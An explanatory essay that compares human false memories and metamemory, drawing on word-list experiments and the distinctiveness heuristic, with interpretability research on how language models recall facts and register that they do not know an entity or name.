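# Can language models detect their own false recollections the way human metamemory does?

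## False memories in people and recall in language models

A person who hears a list containing "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" will often remember hearing "sleep" too, although it was not on the list, because it is associated with the words that were. A language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, can make a mistake that looks much the same. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name occurs so often alongside Chicago in the training text that the model learns a strong link between them, which leads it to the wrong answer.

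The first error is a false recollection, in which a person recalls something they never experienced. The second is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. "Sleep" is wrong about the person's own past, but "Chicago" is wrong about the world, so a model can make this kind of error even when it accurately reproduces a mistake in its training text. A model's recollection of a fact therefore counts as false if the statement is untrue.

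People catch many false recollections before they report them. They do this through metamemory, which means monitoring their own memory and making decisions based on what they notice. A model with an equivalent ability would withhold "Chicago", or at least mark it as doubtful.

### The word-list experiments

The standard laboratory method for producing false recollections is the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) procedure. In 1959 the psychologist James Deese wrote 36 lists of 12 words, each made up of the words people most readily associate with one missing word. The list for "needle" included thread, pin, eye, sewing, sharp and point. Some lists reliably led people to recall the missing word but others did not, mostly depending on how strongly the listed words brought it to mind. The correlation between that strength and the rate of false recall was 0.87.

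Few researchers took notice until Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, repeated the experiment with six lists, most of them among Deese's most effective. They read the lists aloud to 36 undergraduates, at about one word every 1.5 seconds. After each list, the students had two and a half minutes to write down the words they remembered and were told not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard. They also wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists, about the same rate as for words from the middle of a list. Wild guessing cannot explain this, since all other intruding words together turned up on only 14% of the lists. When students wrote down the missing word, it was in the last fifth of the words they recalled 63% of the time and in the first fifth only 2% of the time.

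In a second test, the students saw single words and rated each on a four-point scale from "sure it was new" to "sure it was old", where "old" meant that the word had been on a list. The missing words now served as related lures, which are unstudied test items closely associated with the studied ones.

| Word on the test | Rated old | Sure it was old | Sure it was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied | 86% | 75% | 5% |
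| Related lure | 84% | 58% | 8% |
| Weakly related, unstudied | 21% | near 0 | 44% |
| Unrelated, unstudied | 2% | near 0 | 80% |

The students had little trouble rejecting unrelated words but almost always failed to reject the related lures. Having just written down many of those lures may have made them harder to reject, so Roediger and McDermott ran a second experiment with 24 lists of 15 words, in which students recalled only some lists before the recognition test. False recall rose to 55%. Recalling a list strengthened later memory for its lure as well as for the studied words. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists, all designed to produce the illusion, and found that its strength depended heavily on the list.

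### Recall, recognition and two kinds of remembering

The students first did a recall task, in which they had to produce the words themselves. They then did a recognition task, in which they were given words and judged whether they had met each one before. Recall depends more on searching and organising one's memory. Recognition is easier to score, but its scores need careful interpretation. In *Recognition Memory*, Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell (2022) separate the hit rate, the share of old items a person calls old, from the false alarm rate, the share of new items they call old. Someone who says "old" more freely raises both rates without remembering any better.

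Recognition can also rest on different experiences. *Clinical recognition memory testing in older adults should move beyond accuracy alone* repeats the psychologist George Mandler's example of someone who sees a man on a bus, is sure of having seen his face before, and after some searching remembers that he is the butcher from the supermarket. Familiarity is the bare sense of having met him, while recollection is retrieving the details of where and when, such as the shop and the counter.

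Researchers still dispute whether recollection and familiarity are separate processes. Kwon, Rugg and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory*, describe the rival view that there is one kind of memory evidence and recollection is the stronger end of it. Behavioural data alone have not settled the question, because versions of both theories fit them. The distinction is useful for understanding false recollection either way. People should be able to reject a lure that is merely familiar because they recall no details of it, but this check evidently fails often in the DRM procedure. In their second experiment, Roediger and McDermott asked students whether they could mentally relive hearing a word or only knew that it had been on the list, and concluded that people "remember events that never happened".

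### Monitoring and control

Most metamemory research uses the framework from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. They divide thinking into an object level, where remembering happens, and a meta-level, which holds a working model of the object level. The meta-level monitors the object level by receiving information from it, and controls it by sending instructions to start, continue or stop a search. Control brings back no information of its own, so a system that regulates itself also needs monitoring.

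A student in a DRM experiment who is deciding whether to write "sleep" uses both monitoring and control within a few seconds. The student monitors by noticing that the word feels right, or that no voice comes to mind saying it, and then exercises control by writing it or leaving it out. The instruction to be reasonably confident applies to control, since it sets a stricter standard for writing a word down.

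People's monitoring of their own memory can govern their behaviour even when it is inaccurate. Nelson and Narens treat introspection as an instrument whose distortions are worth studying. In one of their experiments, students had to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it. Their confidence determined when they stopped studying, even though they later recalled only 49% of the items.

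*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), finds no agreed definition of metacognition and notes that many works use the term for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. A model could do this without monitoring its memory, for instance if its second attempt were just another guess. Nelson and Narens's narrower sense is more useful here because it requires a signal about the state of memory and a decision that depends on that signal.

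### How a model recalls a fact

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents it at that point. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, write the step from one layer to the next as

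$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from the current and earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from a feed-forward network (MLP), which works on one token at a time. The model predicts the next word from the last token's hidden state after the last layer.

A language model recalls a fact in roughly three steps. When the text is "Barack Obama was born in the city of", early layers add many of Obama's attributes to the hidden state at the end of "Barack Obama". Attention in the middle layers then carries this information to the last token of the text, where the model predicts the next word. Upper layers extract the attribute needed to complete the text.

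The evidence for this account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, who disabled parts of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and measured the damage:

- **Enrichment.** They translated the hidden state at the end of the subject's name into the words it most favoured. For "Iron Man" these included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. In the higher layers, close to half of the top 50 words were ones that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off early feed-forward networks cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
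- **Transfer.** Preventing the last token from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the sentence cost 35% to 45%, and did its harm at earlier layers. The model thus takes in what the question asks before it takes in the subject.
- **Extraction.** For 68% of the questions, the answer was already the top-ranked word in an attention update to the last token. In the subject's own hidden state the same word had ranked about 1,000th on average, so this step does real selecting.

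Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, in two models that are small by present standards. Later work has broadly supported their account but found a more complicated process. Choe and colleagues compared 17 models and found that in the Qwen family, early attention contributes more to recall than the feed-forward networks do. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises findings that several mechanisms add their contributions together. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched two models for the smallest sets of layers that must process a name before the model can produce a given fact. The sets typically contained several layers, often non-adjacent, and most facts had at least one alternative set that also worked. A fact is therefore unlikely to arrive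 at one identifiable place where a monitor could detect it.

All of this concerns weight memory, which is what a model learned in training and stores in its parameters, or weights. Context memory is the text the model is currently reading, and it can conflict with weight memory. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave the false sentence "The capital of Poland is London" to models that had learned "Warsaw", and counted how often they answered from the context. The distinction matters when comparing models with people. When Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave DRM lists to models, the studied words were only in the context, and the models could still attend to them during the test. A student taking the test can't look back at the list, and a model has no list to look back at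 when it makes an error of weight memory such as "Chicago".

Models also show a gap between recall and recognition. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on 150 invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge a proposed answer correctly before they could produce the answer themselves, and further training on unrelated facts damaged production more than judgment. After training to replace an old answer with a new one, the models produced the new answer but accepted both as correct. Models would behave this way if they judged answers by familiarity and overlooked contradictions.

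### Probes, AUROC and d′

Researchers usually look for a memory signal inside a model by training a probe. They collect hidden states from many answers, label each answer true or false, and fit a simple classifier that turns a hidden state into a score. They then test the probe on answers it has not seen.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random true case a higher score than a random false one. Suppose a probe gives three true answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false answers the scores 0.6 and 0.2. The true answer scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is unaffected by the cutoff used to label answers "true" or "false".

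Memory researchers more often use d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which they calculate from hits and false alarms:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell old items from new ones. Yonelinas and colleagues give an example in which one group has 78% hits and 35% false alarms, and another has 60% and 10%. The first group recognises more of the old items but has a lower d′, 1.16 compared with 1.53.

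The rates in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment give a d′ of 3.13 for studied words against unrelated ones and 0.09 for studied words against related lures. The second figure slightly understates how well the students could tell the words apart, since it rises to 0.47 if only "sure it was old" counts as a yes. Yonelinas and colleagues warn against relying on a single cut-off for this reason, and AUROC avoids the problem by using the whole confidence scale. Pooled over all the students, the confidence ratings give an AUROC of about 0.96 against unrelated words and 0.58 against related lures. The students' confidence thus carried a little information about which memories were false, but far less than the comparison with unrelated words would suggest. Similarly, a detector of model errors can look equally good or bad depending on which errors the test includes.

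Even an excellent score leaves much open, and the comparison with metamemory divides into three questions:

1. Does a signal exist inside the model that differs between true and false recall?
2. Can an outside observer read it?
3. Does the model itself use it, by withholding or changing an answer that it would otherwise give?

If a probe succeeds on new answers, the answer to the first two questions is yes, at least for the kind of question tested. A failure is harder to interpret, because the signal may take a form that a simple classifier misses. Neither result directly addresses the third question, whether the model uses the signal. A researcher with a probe is much like the "spylike" mechanism that Nelson and Narens describe, which has information about a system but no control over it. To show that the model uses the signal, a researcher has to show that the model's answers depend on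 it, for example by altering the signal and checking whether the model declines a question it would otherwise have answered.

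## How people reject a memory when expected details are missing

Missing details gave students in the DRM experiments little reason to reject the related lures, because people remember few details of hearing any one word in a long list. A student who could not recall a voice saying the lure "sleep" might well have been unable to recall one saying "tired," a word that was on the list.

People are better at rejecting a false memory when a true one would contain details they could look for. Most people are sure that they never shook hands with Richard Nixon, although they have no record of not meeting him. They reason that they would remember such a meeting if it had happened. Dodson and Schacter (2002), in *When False Recognition Meets Metacognition*, compare this inference to the distinctiveness heuristic, which people use in memory experiments. Someone using the heuristic works out what detail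 a true memory would contain, searches for it, and rejects the memory if they can't find it.

In recall-to-reject, a person rejects a false memory by recalling a true one that rules it out. *Two types of recollection-based monitoring in younger and older adults* (Gallo, Bell and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a person who has studied lists with exactly three words per category. When "basil" appears in the test, the person recalls parsley, rosemary and thyme, and concludes that basil could not have been on the list. This check requires a rule that makes the two memories incompatible, whereas the distinctiveness heuristic, which relies on missing details, requires a belief about how one's own memory works.

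### Looking for a picture that isn't there

Schacter, Israel and Racine tested the distinctiveness heuristic in 1999 by giving DRM lists to two groups. One group heard each word while looking at a picture of the object, and the other heard each word while looking at it in print. The test used printed words for everyone, so anyone who wanted a picture had to find it in memory. Gallo, Weiss and Schacter (2004), in *Reducing false recognition with criterial recollection tests*, report the results for younger adults:

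| Word on the test | Called old after studying pictures | Called old after studying words |
|---|---|---|
| Studied | 71% | 77% |
| Related lure | 41% | 64% |
| Unrelated, unstudied | 8% | 26% |

Saying a word aloud also leaves a memory that people can look for when they are tested. In an earlier experiment by Dodson and Schacter, 42 students studied 16 lists, either speaking each word as it appeared on the screen or hearing it through headphones. The speakers accepted 51% of the related lures and the listeners 72%, although both groups recognised about three quarters of the studied words.

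The advantage disappeared when each person studied some lists one way and some the other. False recognition was then 55% for lures from picture lists and 54% for lures from word lists, and 58% and 57% for spoken and heard lists. This would be expected if people were using the heuristic, because a word without a picture might now have come from a word list. But it could also happen if people had forgotten which lists had pictures and were demanding a picture for every word.

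To avoid this ambiguity, Dodson and Schacter switched to unrelated words. Their students counted the syllables in 60 items without knowing that a memory test would follow. On the test, each new word appeared twice, with 4 to 48 other items in between, and the researchers warned students to call it new both times. After a long gap, people can easily mistake the repeated word's familiarity for a memory of the study list. The table shows how often students called each kind of item old, with 16 students in each group.

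| Material studied | Studied items | New words, first showing | New words, repeated after 48 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 72% | 16% | 32% |
| All pictures | 71% | 11% | 16% |
| Half pictures | 70% | 15% | 22% |
| A quarter pictures | 58% | 11% | 18% |
| A tenth pictures | 63% | 17% | 30% |

Repetition doubled the false alarms of students who had studied only words, but had much less effect on students who had studied pictures. Studying a quarter of the items as pictures was enough to produce this benefit, but studying a tenth that way was not.

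In another experiment, Dodson and Schacter tested whether people control when they use the heuristic. Two groups studied the same mixture of items, one third of them pictures, and took the same kind of test, which left out every item they had studied as a picture. One group knew this, while the other expected questions about everything. Both groups called 21% of new words old the first time they saw them. When those words appeared again, the figure stayed at 20% to 22% for students who expected questions about pictures but rose to 31% for those who did not. Both groups had studied the same material, so the difference must come from what they expected the test to cover. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the students were controlling their decisions as well as monitoring their memories.

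People also need time to use the heuristic. Dodson and Hege (2005), in *Speeded retrieval abolishes the false memory suppression effect*, found that distinctive study no longer reduced false recognition when people had to respond within about a second of seeing the word.

### How much a missing detail is worth

The strength of the inference depends on how often true and false memories bring the detail with them. Let $r$ be the probability that a true memory includes it and $f$ the probability that a false memory does. If the memory is equally likely to be true or false before the search, Bayes' rule gives

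$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{detail absent}) = \frac{1-r}{(1-r)+(1-f)}$$

Suppose that false memories never include the detail, so $f = 0$. For a memorable event with $r = 0.8$, a failed search lowers the probability that the memory is true from 0.5 to 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17. For a forgettable event with $r = 0.3$, it falls only to 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41. A person who rejected every memory of a forgettable event that lacked the detail would discard 70% of the true ones.

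People seem to take memorability into account. In experiments by Strack and Bless in 1994, people saw pictures mostly of tools, with a few other objects among them. They later found it easy to reject new pictures of other objects, which would have stood out, but much harder to reject new pictures of tools. The new pictures of other objects also looked less like the studied pictures, so they may simply have felt less familiar. Later work by Ghetti and others extended the idea to judgments about whether a past event happened at all, in which people ask themselves how well they would remember the event if it had.

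Under the formula, the students' behaviour with mixed material also seems odd. If people can recall the picture for 80% of the items that had one, but only a quarter of the items did, then $r$ is 0.2. Failing to recall a picture then lowers the probability that the item is old from 0.5 to about 0.44, which gives little reason to reject it. Yet the students who saw pictures with only a quarter of the items made few false alarms.

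Dodson and Schacter suggest that people keep using the heuristic because it has no drawback. In the experiment with different instructions, students who used it recognised 55% of the studied words, compared with 57% for students who did not use it. In the quarter-picture group, however, students recognised only 53% of the items they had studied as words, compared with 72% for students who had studied only words. This would be expected if they were rejecting words because they remembered no picture, even though those words had been studied without one. Huff, Bodner and Fawcett (2014), in *Effects of distinctive encoding on correct and false memory*, combined nine data sets and found that distinctive study also protected people less well against lures when they had studied ordinary lists as well.

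To make this inference about a fact, a language model would likewise need to detect that supporting details are missing and estimate how much detail it should have. If a model has almost no support for a claim about Barack Obama's career, that is a reason to doubt the claim, but the same lack of support would mean much less for a claim about an obscure local politician.

### Recalling something that rules the memory out

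Recall-to-reject can give a more certain answer if the memory it relies on is correct. In the experiment with repeated words, a student who remembered seeing a word a few moments earlier in the test could be sure it was new, because only new words appeared twice. This probably explains why even the students who had studied only words made few extra errors at short gaps. They called 16% of new words old on first showing and 18% when the words reappeared after 4 items.

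The check can work in the DRM procedure too. If an experimenter explains the illusion before people study the lists, some of them will spot that "sleep" is the missing word and make a mental note of it. They can then reject "sleep" on the test by recalling that note.

Recollection rejection falls between the two checks. It happens when someone asked about "sleet" recalls studying "snow" and decides that "sleet" feels familiar only because it resembles "snow". If the person believes that the list contained just one such word, recalling "snow" rules out "sleet". Otherwise, the vivid memory of "snow" may only make them notice that they have no similarly vivid memory of "sleet", which is closer to the distinctiveness heuristic.

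Gallo and colleagues tested both checks together in 56 younger adults (average age 19) and 56 older adults (average age 72). Participants studied ten DRM lists as either pictures or words. They then saw a "helper list" of ten lures and were told that none had been on the study lists, so they could later reject these lures by remembering the helper list. People who had studied pictures also saw the helper list as pictures, so they could not reject its lures by noticing that they remembered no picture. The table shows how often participants wrongly said they had studied a lure.

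| Lure | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, not on the helper list | 46% | 47% |
| Strong, on the helper list | 31% | 51% |
| Weak, not on the helper list | 14% | 19% |
| Weak, on the helper list | 31% | 44% |

Younger adults benefited from both checks. The helper list cut their false recognition of strong lures by 15 percentage points. Studying pictures cut it by 13 points for strong lures that were not on the helper list and by 5 points for those that were. This difference was in the expected direction, since the heuristic should help less with lures that people had seen as pictures, but it was not statistically significant on its own.

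The helper list increased false memories of weak lures, which people had rarely misremembered before. Seeing these words on the helper list made them familiar, and people sometimes forgot which list the words had come from. Recall-to-reject therefore depends on source monitoring, or working out where a memory came from.

Older adults gained nothing from the helper list, which was predictable because memory for sources declines with age. They also had no reliable benefit from pictures. This was surprising because Dodson and Schacter, in *Aging and Strategic Retrieval Processes*, had found that studying pictures instead of words reduced older adults' false alarms to repeated new words from 38% to 17%, close to the rate for younger adults. Older people can evidently use the distinctiveness heuristic even when they struggle to recall where they came across a word.

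Gallo and colleagues suspect the helper list interfered. Many of the older participants said it confused them more than it helped, and they may have tried so hard to remember it that they never asked themselves whether a picture was missing. This is speculative, and a simpler explanation is that they had not taken in the pictures properly, since they recognised fewer studied items after pictures than after words. But the heuristic also failed in a subset of participants who recognised studied items equally well in both conditions.

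### Rejecting a lure or never thinking of it

Distinctive study could reduce false memories without people rejecting any memories. Looking at a picture of each object may draw attention to that object and away from what the list has in common. The missing word would then get less of a boost during study and feel less familiar in the test. Memory researchers call this explanation impoverished relational encoding.

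Hege and Dodson (2004), in *Why distinctive information reduces false memories*, tested this explanation separately from the heuristic by removing any reason to hold lures back. They had 42 students study six lists as pictures or as words, then asked them to write down everything they remembered and any related words that came to mind. A lure such as "sleep" was therefore an acceptable answer, and the heuristic should have made no difference. But students who had studied pictures wrote down only 34% of the lures, compared with 66% for those who had studied words, because pictures had made the lures less likely to come to mind.

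The students then ticked the items they believed had been on the lists. In the combined results of this and a second experiment, students who had studied words ticked 45% of the lures they had written down, compared with 29% for students who had studied pictures. Both groups ticked about 85% of the studied items. All of these lures had come to mind, so weaker encoding does not obviously explain why the picture group rejected more of them. Hege and Dodson conclude that both mechanisms contribute, though they accept that the lures may still have felt fainter to the picture group.

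In the second experiment, some students received the usual instruction to recall only studied items. If they had been using the heuristic to withhold lures, the difference between pictures and words should have grown, but it did not. Hege and Dodson suggest that people may not check for missing details during recall because they are busy producing the items. This matters for the comparison with language models, which usually have to produce an answer rather than just judge one.

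The evidence for a deliberate check is stronger in recognition. Weaker links between the words on a list cannot explain why people who studied pictures also rejected more unrelated words, or why a change of instructions or a time limit removed the benefit. But people who have studied pictures might also expect old items to feel more familiar, and so require more familiarity before accepting an item. To test this, Gallo, Weiss and Schacter had students study words paired with a picture, with the same word in red letters, or with both. Later tests asked either "did you see a picture of this?" or "did you see this in red?" Students made fewer false claims about pictures than about red words, even when the experimenters had made the red words more familiar than the pictures. The kind of detail people expected therefore mattered, not just how familiar the item felt.

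More recent work has measured the two mechanisms separately. In Huff, Bodner and Gretz (2020), in *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm*, 66 students read DRM words aloud while another 66 worked them out from anagrams, such as "terhad" for "thread". Solving anagrams reduced false recognition of the missing words from 62% to 48%. To see how much of this came from encoding, Huff and colleagues calculated d′ for lures from studied lists against lures from lists that the students had never seen. It fell from 1.33 to 1.10, which suggests that the anagram group had stored less that could make the lures seem old. They measured the strictness of the students' decisions with

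$$\lambda = z(1 - \text{false alarm rate})$$

where the false alarms are to lures from the unseen lists. This rose from 0.98 to 1.17, which suggests stricter monitoring. The interpretation relies on the assumption that people apply the same standard to lures from both kinds of list.

### False details and suggestible expectations

The distinctiveness heuristic works only if false memories lack the detail that true ones contain. That may not hold in illusory recollection, where people seem to remember specific details of something that never happened. Roediger and McDermott's students reported this for words they had not heard, and *Examining the effects of pleasantness ratings on correct and false recognition* describes the experience of recognising a lure as comparable to recognising a studied word.

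In the formula, illusory recollection raises $f$. Suppose again that $r$ is 0.8, but that false memories now include the detail 40% of the time. After a failed search, the probability that the memory is true is still only 0.25. A successful search is the greater danger, because it raises that probability to only $r/(r+f)$, or about 0.67. A third of the memories that pass the check are false, yet the person has what looks like good evidence for them. If $f$ were as high as $r$, checking for the detail would not help the person tell true memories from false ones.

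Expecting to remember richer details gives people some protection against false memories. Gallo, Weiss and Schacter argue that an illusory recollection is less likely to match what people expect to remember about a picture than about a printed word. A vague impression of having seen "sleep" might pass for a memory of reading the word, but not for a memory of a particular drawing.

The heuristic can also fail because a person misjudges how memorable an event would have been. Mazzoni and Kirsch proposed in 2002 that people respond to a suggestion about their past in two stages. They first search for a memory. If they find none, they ask whether they would expect to remember the event, and they reject the suggestion if they would. If the event seems forgettable, they consider other evidence, such as how plausible the event is and whether they trust the person suggesting it.

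People do not always reject a false event that they would certainly have remembered. Experimenters have led people to remember childhood balloon rides that never took place, and to remember kissing a magnifying glass when they had not. *Are memorability judgements suggestible?* (Wan, Nash and Pennington, 2025) investigated whether suggestion changes how memorable people judge an event to be. Someone who hears that an event happened might conclude that it was easy to forget.

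Five online experiments included 1,544 people in total. In the largest, 886 people looked at 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and plants. They then rated the memorability of old and new pictures from 1 to 6, with some of the new ones falsely labeled as old. For pictures that other people had found memorable, the false label lowered the average rating from 3.94 to 3.70. For forgettable pictures, it made almost no difference (2.55 without the label and 2.52 with it).

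A shift in this direction would weaken the heuristic, because it lowers the person's estimate of $r$ for the events where a missing memory should count most. But the shift was only a quarter of a point on a six-point scale, which seems unlikely to lead anyone to believe they have forgotten a balloon ride. An earlier experiment in the series, with pictures of hamsters, found almost no effect. However, Wan and colleagues deliberately used a mild suggestion and did not test whether repeated or more elaborate ones would have a larger effect.

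## How models register that a fact is missing

A language model has to produce a next word even when it holds no facts about the subject. Researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with a name unfamiliar to the model, and it answered "Pickleball". When they asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

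The answer "Pickleball" is easy to explain, because a sentence that begins this way almost always ends with a sport. For the model to apologize instead, its internal state must differ between Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan, and that difference must affect the answer.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this difference with sparse autoencoders. A hidden state packs many pieces of information together, and a single number in it usually means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a simple network that learns to unpack them. It rewrites the hidden state $x$ as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

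$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a pattern of numbers as long as the hidden state, $a_j(x)$ is the strength of that pattern in $x$, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding the hidden state inaccurately and for using many patterns at once, so most of the strengths are zero for any given word. Researchers call each pattern a feature, and can work out what it stands for by reading the texts in which it is active.

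An autoencoder, unlike a probe, learns without labels, so Ferrando and colleagues added them afterwards. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it and as unknown if every answer was wrong, and they dropped the names in between. To find features for unknown names, they took the share of unknown names on which each feature was active and subtracted the share of known names. They reversed the subtraction to find features for known names. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.8 as a feature for unknown names.

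To find features that worked for every kind of subject, the researchers gave each feature four scores, one per kind, and chose the features whose lowest score was highest. The best features were in the middle layers, around layer 9 of 26 in the smaller model. The unknown-name feature responded to a basketball player called "Wilson Brown", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were more active on these titles, and the known-name features were less active.

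The misspelling "Michael Joordan" also activated the unknown-name feature. A person would still recognize the name and recall plenty about Jordan, so this example suggests that the feature depends heavily on spelling.

### Changing the features changes the answer

To test whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown subjects. As it processed each question, they added a multiple of one feature to the hidden state at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the question:

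$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

The model refused almost every question when the researchers increased the unknown-name feature, and slightly fewer than usual when they increased the known-name feature. For example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown when neither feature was changed, but invented an answer when the known-name feature was increased. Increasing the unknown-name feature made it decline a question about a famous player.

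The added pattern was about twice the size of the hidden state, so the experiment shows what the feature can do but less about its ordinary role. Removing the feature gives better evidence of that role. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write the pattern into the hidden state, refusals fell sharply, which shows that the model's ordinary refusals depended on it. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

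The features also affect recall. In the account from Geva and colleagues, attention carries facts from the subject's name to the end of the text. Ferrando and colleagues found that the parts of Gemma that do this attend more strongly to known names. Increasing the unknown-name feature reduced this attention, even for known names, and increasing the known-name feature raised it. An unfamiliar name can therefore lead the model to refuse and also reduce how much of what it does know about the name reaches the end of the text.

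The signal had much less influence on what the model said about its own knowledge. The researchers asked the smaller Gemma model whether it was sure it knew a particular player or song, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Changing the features shifted this answer only a little.

Refusals also failed to prevent many errors. Among questions that an older Gemma chat model had answered, Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature was active on statements about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Even when the model went on to answer wrongly, its hidden state contained some sign of the error before the answer began.

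### Refusal as the default

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to refuse a question. They broke the model's computation into features and followed how each one raised or lowered the probability of the reply's first word. A group of "can't answer" features was active by default whenever the text was formatted as a chat, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group. When a name was familiar, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppressed both the "can't answer" and the unfamiliar-name features, which allowed the model to answer.

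The researchers tested this account by strengthening the features for known names and answers while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model stopped refusing and named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. The intervention made the model answer without supplying the missing fact, which is good evidence that the model handles recognition separately from facts.

This arrangement should fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact, and the researchers found such a case. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. When asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers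 suppressed them strongly, the model refused. Karpathy's name had apparently been familiar enough to prevent a refusal, and the model then gave a plausible title from his field.

This was a single example, and some other interventions failed. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions that worked were usually much stronger than the features' normal activity. The circuit is therefore only part of the explanation.

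### Replications and limits

An independent forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, repeats some of this work on the version of Gemma without chat training. The experiment added 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin while the model completed the sentence about Batkin. At twice their normal strength, the features raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top prediction. At five times their normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6% because the intervention disrupted the model's processing in general. Many of these features presumably represent basketball, so the result may show that Jordan's attributes can be transferred to Batkin, and is weaker evidence about recognition.

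The post also describes 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the unknown names. Removing them lowered the probability of "basketball" for Jordan by only 1.8%, while removing 535 random features lowered it by 7.0% on average. If Gemma has a general recognition mechanism, these shared features are not a vital part of it for this prompt. Some of the disagreement with the original study may arise because the author used a different kind of feature.

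This version of Gemma also had no default refusal, as we would expect if a model learns to distinguish familiar names in its initial training and chat training later connects that signal to refusal. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on Gemma before chat training, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat version.

Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, found a similar signal in the Pythia models, which have had no chat training. The full training text of these models is public, so the researchers could check which names occurred in it. They compared real people, companies and products with invented ones with similar-sounding names. In the samples they checked, the typical real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the category, and the typical invented name at most twice. A probe on the hidden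 state at the end of the name distinguished the two groups with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters.

The models made little use of this information. Someone who does not know where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can still truthfully say he was born in "his hometown". The Pythia models mostly named a specific place, whether the person was real or invented. Srinivas and colleagues then compared the probabilities each model assigned to a wrong specific answer and a correct vague one. The vague answer was more probable in the smaller models, and the specific answer was more probable in the larger ones. Adding a sentence or two about the subject shifted probability further toward specific answers, even though the added text did not contain the answer.

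Chat models use the signal inconsistently too. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, built 62,411 non-existent terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Dock Hill miners' strike". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then questioned 23 models about the invented terms and names, either asking whether the thing existed or assuming that it did. The table shows how often five of the models neither declined to answer nor expressed doubt when asked about invented terms.

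| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |

The second column somewhat overstates the problem, because Jung and Gonen counted every substantive answer as a hallucination. Anyone who knows that levamisole is a drug could suggest a sensible meaning for "levamisole dermatitis", one of their invented terms. But the same pattern appeared with invented events and works, which are harder to interpret from their names. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly accepted that these existed 9% of the time, but supplied a meaning for 31% of them.

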